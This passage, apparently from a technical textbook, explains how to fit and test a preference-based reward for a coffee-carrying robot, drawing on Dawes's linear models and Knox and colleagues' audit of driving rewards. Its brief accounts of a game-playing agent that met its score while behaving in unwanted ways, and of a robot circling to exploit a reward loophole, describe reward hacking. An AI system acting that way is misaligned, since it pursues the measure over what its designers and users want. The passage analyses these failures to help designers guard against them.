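A larger network is therefore worth trying for the mug robot when the weighted reward keeps mispredicting choices that a person makes consistently, and adding plausible features hasn't helped. The designer also needs either roughly a hundred answers from that person or a good reason to pool answers from several people, plus a separate set of answers for checking the result. If the person gives different answers to the same question, a network will mostly learn the noise.

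### Pooling several people's answers

Sharing answers between people means each person has to answer fewer questions, and a household may want a single reward anyway. The obvious method is to pool everyone's comparisons and fit one set of weights with the logistic rule. The resulting reward can rank b above a even when every person prefers a to b.

Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy discuss this failure for language models, where the options are written responses, in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026). They credit the proof to Ge and colleagues, who showed in 2024 that the failure affects a broad class of fitting methods, including the logistic one. The fitted reward can also contradict a majority. The argument is general, so it also applies to routes.

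In a hypothetical household of five, a mug robot makes cheerful remarks as it goes by. Everyone values each extra tenth of a metre of room at 1 point. Four people value each remark at 10 points, and the fifth deducts 10 points for each. The robot can make four trips, all slow enough to be safe, and everyone compares every pair of trips without making a mistake.

| Trip | Clearance | Remarks | Score for each of the four | Score for the fifth | Pooled reward |
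|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9 m | 0 | 9 | 9 | −0.86 |
| b | 0.8 m | 0 | 8 | 8 | −0.77 |
| c | 0.3 m | 1 | 13 | −7 | 0.06 |
| d | 0.8 m | 5 | 58 | −42 | 0.96 |

All five people prefer a to b, because a gives them more room and is otherwise the same. But the pooled reward ranks b higher. Its best-fitting weights are about 0.34 for each remark and −0.10 for each extra tenth of a metre, which wrongly implies that people dislike having more room.

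The logistic rule causes this because it converts a split vote into a difference in reward. Four people out of five choose d over b, and d has five more remarks than b. Four out of five also choose c over b, although c has only one more remark than b and half a metre less room. If only remarks mattered, one extra remark should have persuaded fewer people than five extra remarks did. The fit can partly explain the equal votes by making closeness add to the reward. The vote on a and b is evidence against that, but it is only one of six comparisons, and the two trips differ by just a tenth of a metre.

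All five people in this household answered honestly and without mistakes, and a weighted sum can express each person's preferences. More answers from the same people about the same pairs would give the same weights. A more flexible formula isn't a reliable fix either, since Nasipuri and colleagues cite a 2026 proof by Hollender and Kraiczy that polynomial rewards of limited degree can fail in the same way.

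Nasipuri and colleagues add a small correction to each option's weighted score, and look for the smallest corrections that make the rewards agree with unanimous preferences, and with majority preferences except where these form a circle. But a correction exists only for an option that people have already compared, so a robot facing a new route has only the weights to use. They therefore add a second method, which penalises each comparison that the weights get wrong without the corrections, and accepts larger corrections in return. On a real dataset that records which person gave each answer, these weights produced 16.12% fewer violations than the ordinary logistic fit, though many violations remained.

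For a household, it's easier to fit each person's weights separately and then average them. In the example, the average is 1 point for each tenth of a metre and 6 for each remark, which ranks a above b. If everyone prefers one option to another and each person's weights reflect that, the averaged weights will too, because the preferred option scores higher under every set of weights. But doubling one person's weights doubles their influence on the average without changing their own ranking, so the designer has to choose a common scale and justify it.

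The averaged weights would also make the robot chatter at the one person who hates chatter. If the robot can recognize the person it is passing, the designer can keep the five sets of weights separate and have the robot use that person's set.

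## Judging whether the weighted reward is good enough

Suppose the designer fits the mug robot's weights to 40 of a person's choices, and the resulting reward correctly predicts 18 of 20 further choices. This is weaker evidence that the reward is good enough than it seems. Psychologists learned in the 1970s that weighted sums often predict well even when nobody chose the weights carefully. The robot's task is also harder than predicting choices, because it searches for the route with the highest score.

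### Equal and random weights

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) calls a linear model "proper" if its weights are chosen to predict an outcome as accurately as possible, and "improper" if they are equal, intuitive or random. It summarises a 1974 article by Dawes and Corrigan that compared such models with human judges on five tasks.

In the first task, 29 clinical psychologists used 11 scores from a personality questionnaire to predict whether each of 861 psychiatric patients had a psychosis or a neurosis. In the next two, students at Illinois and Oregon predicted the first-year grades of the same 90 graduate students from 10 measures, such as test scores and ratings by peers. The fourth compared an admissions committee's ratings with the ratings that faculty gave the same students years later. In the fifth, people estimated values that experimenters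 had assigned to ellipses according to their size, shape and greyness.

For each task, Dawes and Corrigan drew 10,000 sets of random weights. They fixed only the sign of each weight, so a better test score always raised the predicted grade. Before applying the weights, they put the variables on a common scale, because otherwise a test score of 700 would affect the prediction far more than a grade average of 3.5. The table gives the correlations between the predicted and true outcomes, where 1 is perfect prediction.

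| Task | Human judges | Sum fitted to each judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Best-fitting weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

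On average, random weights did at least as well as the judges on every task, and equal weights did even better. Most of the correlations are modest, so these sums predicted well only compared with the judges. Carefully chosen weights also helped with the psychiatric patients, where the researchers had far more cases to learn from. Dawes reports that best-fitting weights need about 15 to 20 cases per variable before they predict new cases better than equal weights.

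Sums with different weights tend to be correlated because they combine the same features. Suppose speed and room are on a common scale and vary independently across routes. A score that counts speed twice and room once still has a correlation of 0.80 with a score that counts room twice and speed once.

A reward that predicts 18 of a person's 20 choices may still not contain the person's real trade-off between seconds and metres. The column for sums fitted to each judge gives a similar case. These sums predicted outcomes better than the judges themselves, and Dawes first thought this was because the weights captured each judge's expertise and left out fatigue and boredom. In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes (1972) withdrew that explanation because random weights did about as well.

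How well the weighted sums agree also depends on which routes are being scored. Dawes notes that the agreement seems to hold generally as long as the variables are not negatively correlated. But a motion planner discards routes that are both slow and short on room, so among the remaining routes, a faster one usually leaves less room. If r is the correlation between speed and room, the two scores in the example correlate at (4 + 5r)/(5 + 4r). This is zero at r = −0.8, where someone who cares twice as much about speed and someone who cares twice as much about room would rank the routes in unrelated orders. Rough weights are therefore good enough to discard bad routes, but not to choose among those that remain.

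Dawes is more encouraging about features, arguing that people are good at choosing which ones to look at but bad at combining them. In one study he describes, doctors coded biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the severity of each case. Their ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a weighted sum of the features they had coded did.

### People who refuse to trade off

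In a weighted sum, enough of one good thing makes up for a lack of another, but people don't always choose that way. In 1972 Tversky described a rule called elimination by aspects, in which a person considers one requirement at a time and drops every option that fails it. For example, someone might drop all routes with less than 0.8 m of room, however fast they are, then all routes that take longer than 30 seconds, and continue until one is left. In Tversky's model the order of the requirements is partly random, but more important ones tend to come first.

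A sum can still predict most of such a person's choices. Suppose someone rates speed and room from 1 to 5 and accepts a pass only if both are at least 3. Nine of the 25 combinations qualify. A designer who adds the two ratings and accepts any total of 7 or more gets 22 of the 25 right. The three errors are the pass with 3 for both, which the sum wrongly rejects, and the two passes with a 5 and a 2, which it wrongly accepts.

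In the 1972 paper, Dawes explains why this happens so often. If more of a feature is never worse, regardless of the other features' levels, a weighted sum usually approximates the true rule closely. For example, the experimenters calculated the ellipses' values by multiplying the three properties in pairs and adding the products. Although this formula consisted entirely of interactions, equal weights still achieved a correlation of 0.97. The approximation can fail when more of a feature is sometimes worse, as with people who like a fast robot only at a distance.

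Measurement errors make a weighted sum look even better. Suppose a person requires the robot to pass at least 0.8 m away, but the robot's sensor is inaccurate. A pass measured at 1.2 m is more likely to have met this requirement than one measured at 0.9 m, so the person is more likely to accept it. A higher distance reading can also offset a doubtful speed reading. The best prediction from the sensor data therefore trades distance against speed, even though the person does not.

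A designer can't infer from accurate predictions that a person is willing to trade distance for time. A better test is to ask the person whether any saving of time would make a pass at 0.3 m acceptable. If the answer is no, the preference belongs in a hard constraint.

### Why a good predictor can be a bad objective

The sum that gave the right answer for 22 of 25 passes can still lead the planner to a bad choice. Suppose the planner can choose only between a pass rated 3 for both speed and room and one rated 5 for speed and 2 for room. It picks the second because its total is 7 rather than 6, but the person would have refused that pass and accepted the first.

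A missing feature can cause worse errors. Suppose the robot kept the mug level on every trip that people compared. The designer fits a reward with only time and closeness, at 20 points per metre, and it predicts every choice, including those set aside for checking. The planner then finds route D, which stays 1.0 m away and saves time by swinging the arm over a chair. D takes 24 seconds, 2 seconds less than route B, but it spills the coffee on the floor.

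| Route | Duration | Metres short of 1 m | What happens to the coffee | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 s | 0.6 | Arrives | −32 |
| B | 26 s | 0 | Arrives | −26 |
| D | 24 s | 0 | Spills | −24 |

The tilt was zero on every recorded trip, so more comparisons of the same sort would not have helped. Adding tilt to the formula isn't enough either, because a penalty of 0 per degree and a penalty of 1,000 per degree fit the answers equally well. The designer has to show people some tilted mugs or set the tilt penalty by judgement.

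Searching for the best route also tends to select one whose score is too high. Suppose many routes are equally good, and each one's score is off by a random amount, typically about one point. The top-scoring route out of 10 will look about 1.5 points better than it is. Out of 1,000, it will look more than 3 points better, because a larger set of routes usually includes larger errors. Checking predictions on randomly chosen routes therefore tends to underestimate the error on the route the robot takes.

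OpenAI described an early case in a post that the AI Incident Database reproduces. An agent trained on a video game scored 20% higher on average than human players but behaved in a way its designers did not want. OpenAI observed that easily measured stand-ins for a goal often work well but sometimes lead to dangerous actions.

Remus and Jenicke raised a similar objection to Dawes's models in 1978, complaining that a correlation doesn't account for how serious each mistake is. Dawes replied that most social decisions mean picking the best from a set of candidates, which depends on ranking them well. That reply is reasonable for student admissions but much weaker for a robot, because a reward can rank nearly every route correctly and still give the highest score to one that scalds someone.

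Sums can work well as objectives when people have examined the options beforehand. Dawes describes a dispute in the 1970s over ammunition for the Denver police. Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and had ballistics experts rate each available bullet on stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers used equal ones. They found a bullet with more stopping power and less risk of injury than the old one, and the city adopted it. A mug robot would be in a similar position if it chose from a dozen routes that somebody had inspected, but not if it generated a new route on every trip.

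### Nineteen rewards for driving

In a 2023 survey of autonomous driving, Knox and colleagues showed that published rewards could fail badly. They reviewed 19 publications from 2017 to 2020 that used reinforcement learning for driving, and examined 10 closely, usually after corresponding with the researchers. They then devised eight checks that a designer can run on any reward, including a reward learned from people's answers. Failing any of the first five checks indicates a fault, and failing any of the last three is a warning.

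| Check | Finding in the driving publications | Mug robot that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe reward shaping | 13 of 19 clearly rewarded ways of driving as well as results | Earns points for staying in the middle of the hallway, even when someone needs to get past |
| 2. A ranking that contradicts what people agree on | 7 of 9 testable rewards ranked a crash above staying parked | Scores more for hitting someone halfway than for staying in the kitchen |
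| 3. Undesired tolerance of risk | None of the 9 required safer driving than a drunk 16–17-year-old's | Sets off even when a spill is likely |
| 4. Loopholes that a robot can learn | One racing car kept to the middle of the track at the expense of a better line | Earns points for approaching the person, loses none for retreating, and goes round in circles |
| 5. Missing attributes | All 10 lacked at least one, in the reviewers' judgement | Ignores the tilt of the mug |
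| 6. Redundant attributes | No count, but a collision penalty and a repair-cost penalty can both charge for the same damage | Loses points for spilt coffee and again for a wet floor |
| 7. Design by trial and error | All 8 teams that described their process had adjusted the reward until the car behaved well | Has weights tuned in a single hallway |
| 8. Incomplete description of the problem | Only 1 of 10 publications described it fully | Comes with no record of whether a trip ends at a collision |

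Reward shaping, in the first check, means adding rewards that guide a machine while it learns. It is tempting in driving because a car gets little feedback until the end of a trip. One published reward, for example, penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Some forms of shaping provably leave the best policies unchanged, but none of the eight closely examined publications that used shaping discussed such a guarantee or separated the guidance from the true goal.

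Knox and colleagues distinguish reward shaping from a trade-off between real goals. If saving fuel and avoiding crashes are both real goals and are weighted correctly, giving up some of one for the other can improve the trip as a whole. Rewarding a car for keeping to the centre of the lane is shaping. Keeping to the centre has no value of its own, so the car can earn more of this reward while driving worse overall.

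A simple way to fix the mug robot that circles is to take away as many points for each metre it retreats as it gains for each metre it approaches, so that a full circle earns nothing.

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They estimated both scores from each reward's formula, along with the score for a successful trip. Five of the nine were:

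| Driving task | Parked | Crash halfway | Successful trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated town | 0 | 501 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout | −50 | 601.5 | 1,225 |
| Overtaking on a highway | 0 | 673.9 | 1,357.9 |
| Crossing an intersection | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −120 | about −2,342 | −31.4 |

Only the last two rank crashing below staying parked. The article prints the crowd task's crash score as −515.71, but the formula gives about −2,342. That value also fits the article's final result.

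The simulated town shows how a reward can rank outcomes in the wrong order. The car earned 1 point for each metre of progress, lost 0.00002 points for total collision damage, and lost another 2 points for leaving the lane. Once the car had driven about two metres, a drive that ended in a crash therefore scored higher than staying parked.

These scores depend on guesses about speeds and distances, and Knox and colleagues did not discount later rewards, though nearly all the original researchers did. Different guesses would hardly make a reward like the one for the simulated town acceptable. But other judgments are less certain. The racing car came from a video game, where crashing is part of the fun, and the count of missing attributes depends on what the reviewers thought a complete list should contain.

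The survey also covers research practice at the time, mostly in simulators, rather than cars on the road today. The Autopian's *Waymo Report Suggests Automated Vehicles Are Better At Avoiding Crashes Than Humans* describes a study by the robotaxi company Waymo, which found that its cars had 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. This is the company's own result, and it doesn't show what objective, if any, the cars optimise.

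### How many crashes a reward would accept

Ranking a crash below staying parked is a low bar, because any trip carries some risk. The third check measures how much risk a reward accepts. Its indifference point is the probability of success at which the reward rates a gamble and a safe option equally. With p as that probability:

score for parked = p × score for success + (1 − p) × score for crash

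If a car earns 10 points for completing a 10 km trip, 0 for staying parked and −100 for crashing halfway, the equation becomes 0 = 10p − 100(1 − p), so p is 10/11, or about 91%. At that success rate, the car completes ten trips for every crash. The ten trips cover 100 km and the failed one covers 5 km, so under this reward, driving with one crash per 105 km scores as well as staying parked.

A safer policy still scores higher, and a good planner may find one, so the car won't necessarily crash every 105 km. But if the best policy available crashed every 110 km, sending the car out would score higher than leaving it parked.

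Suppose the designer instead wants the car to stay parked unless it can drive 500,000 km per crash. That is 50,000 trip lengths. The crash accounts for half a trip, which leaves 49,999.5 successful trips worth 10 points each. The crash penalty must therefore be 499,995 points, about 5,000 times the original.

Converting points into money is one way to see whether such a number is absurd. If a successful trip is worth $10, the crash penalty is about $500,000. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every attribute in money, and note that the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. By that value, the penalty makes a crash as bad as a 4% chance of a death. That may be too high or too low, but people can at least argue about it. The difficulties with asking people for prices still apply to less tangible things, such as a frightening pass.

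Both rewards that had passed the second check failed this one. A collision every 0.11 km was acceptable under the reward for crossing an intersection, as was one every 1.02 km under the reward for driving through a crowd. Knox and colleagues compared these with the rate of police-reported crashes among US drivers aged 16 and 17, multiplied by 37 to account for drunkenness. Even under the stricter reward, a car that crashed at 2,000 times this adjusted rate would be acceptable. In *Brad Knox*, a later profile on the Future of Life Institute's website, Knox gives the figure as 4,000 without explaining the difference, but the reward fails with either figure.

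The comparison makes the rewards look somewhat worse than they are. Both tasks covered only a few dozen metres of difficult driving, while human drivers cover many easy kilometres between intersections, and many minor collisions are never reported to the police. These differences could explain part of the gap, but hardly a factor of 2,000.

A more practical objection is that a large penalty can stop a machine from learning. A beginner crashes often, so a car with a penalty of 499,995 may correctly learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that researchers can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves. The reward that describes the goal shouldn't depend on how well the car currently drives. This seems right, since a low penalty that helps a robot learn in a simulator becomes dangerous if somebody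 forgets to raise it.

### Five tests, and when to stop

Knox and colleagues found no established way to measure how closely a reward matches what people want, so there is no standard threshold for a good enough reward. The designer can still run several tests, starting with the easiest and ending with the one that exposes people to the robot. After any change to the features or weights, the designer should repeat the earlier tests, because the planner will then optimize routes for a different reward.

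The designer should first test the fitted weights on held-out comparisons, which are choices they set aside before fitting. The most informative ones are pairs like A and B, which different plausible weights rank differently, because even random weights will get the easy pairs right. The designer should also try equal weights on standardised features. If equal weights predict the held-out choices as well as the fitted weights do, the person's answers have not determined their weights.

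A person's inconsistency limits how accurately any reward can predict their choices. If they give the same answer 82% of the time when a question is repeated, they are probably giving their usual answer about 90% of the time, so even a perfect reward would predict only about 90% of their answers. Small samples add uncertainty, since 18 correct predictions out of 20 is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 70% to 97%. Deployment should stop if the accuracy is clearly below the person's limit, or if the person repeatedly picks a route that the reward scores much lower than the alternative.

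Next, the designer should look at extreme trajectories in a simulator. These include the highest-scoring routes the planner can find and some deliberately bad ones, such as never leaving the kitchen, hitting someone halfway, circling, or leaving the coffee halfway down the hall. Knox and colleagues point out that if reward grows evenly with progress, always stopping halfway earns as much as completing half the trips and cancelling the rest. Most people would rather have half their coffees delivered than all of them left in the hallway.

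The reward should not be deployed if even one route that everyone considers worse than B scores higher than B, however well the reward did on the comparisons. Route D is one such route. To find out whether the reward encourages a route's fault, the designer can change the route just enough to remove the fault, then score it again. If keeping the mug level makes D take 26 seconds, its score falls from −24 to −26, so the reward encourages the spill.

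Arithmetic is enough to find indifference points, but someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Take spills as an example, since collisions with people should already have a separate limit. Suppose a delivery earns 60 points and loses 26 for the 26 seconds it takes, for a total of 34, while staying in the kitchen scores 0 and a trip with a spill scores −500. Delivering then scores at least as well as staying in the kitchen if there are about 15 clean deliveries per spill. At ten trips a day, that allows a spill every day and a half. If the household would rather fetch its own coffee than clean up more than once in 50 trips, a spill has to score −1,666 or lower. Deployment should stop whenever the reward allows more risk than the people who bear it accept.

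The fourth test is to try the reward in new surroundings without changing the weights. Knox and colleagues warn that a designer who tunes a reward by trial and error can fit it too closely to the original setting, and even to the learning algorithm and the length of training. To choose new settings, the designer can list everything that stayed the same in the data, then vary it. Perhaps the floor was always dry, nobody used a wheelchair, and only one person was in the hallway. The designer should run these trials in a simulator first, then with cold water and no bystanders.

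An occasional awkward route may only require a small adjustment to the weights, but deployment should stop if no adjustment can fix the problem. For example, if the hallway needs a closeness penalty above 10 per metre and the kitchen needs one below 7, no single weight works in both rooms. The reward is probably missing something that distinguishes them.

Last, people should try the robot at home, with it carrying lukewarm water at first. Knox and colleagues caution that satisfaction surveys rely on biased self-reports, and suggest that what people do afterwards, such as using a service again, may be better evidence. Frequent use may only mean that people want the coffee, so the designer should also watch whether they wait in a doorway until the robot has gone, take the mug early or switch the robot off. Visitors' reactions matter too, since visitors didn't choose the weights.

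To make this evidence easier to interpret, the robot could use the fitted weights in some weeks and a plain rule in others, such as always passing slowly at 1 m, without telling people which is which. The trial should end at once if there is any injury, unexpected contact, or sign that people are avoiding the robot. If people are no happier with the fitted weights than with the plain rule, the household should use the plain rule, which is easier to inspect and gives the planner fewer ways to go wrong.
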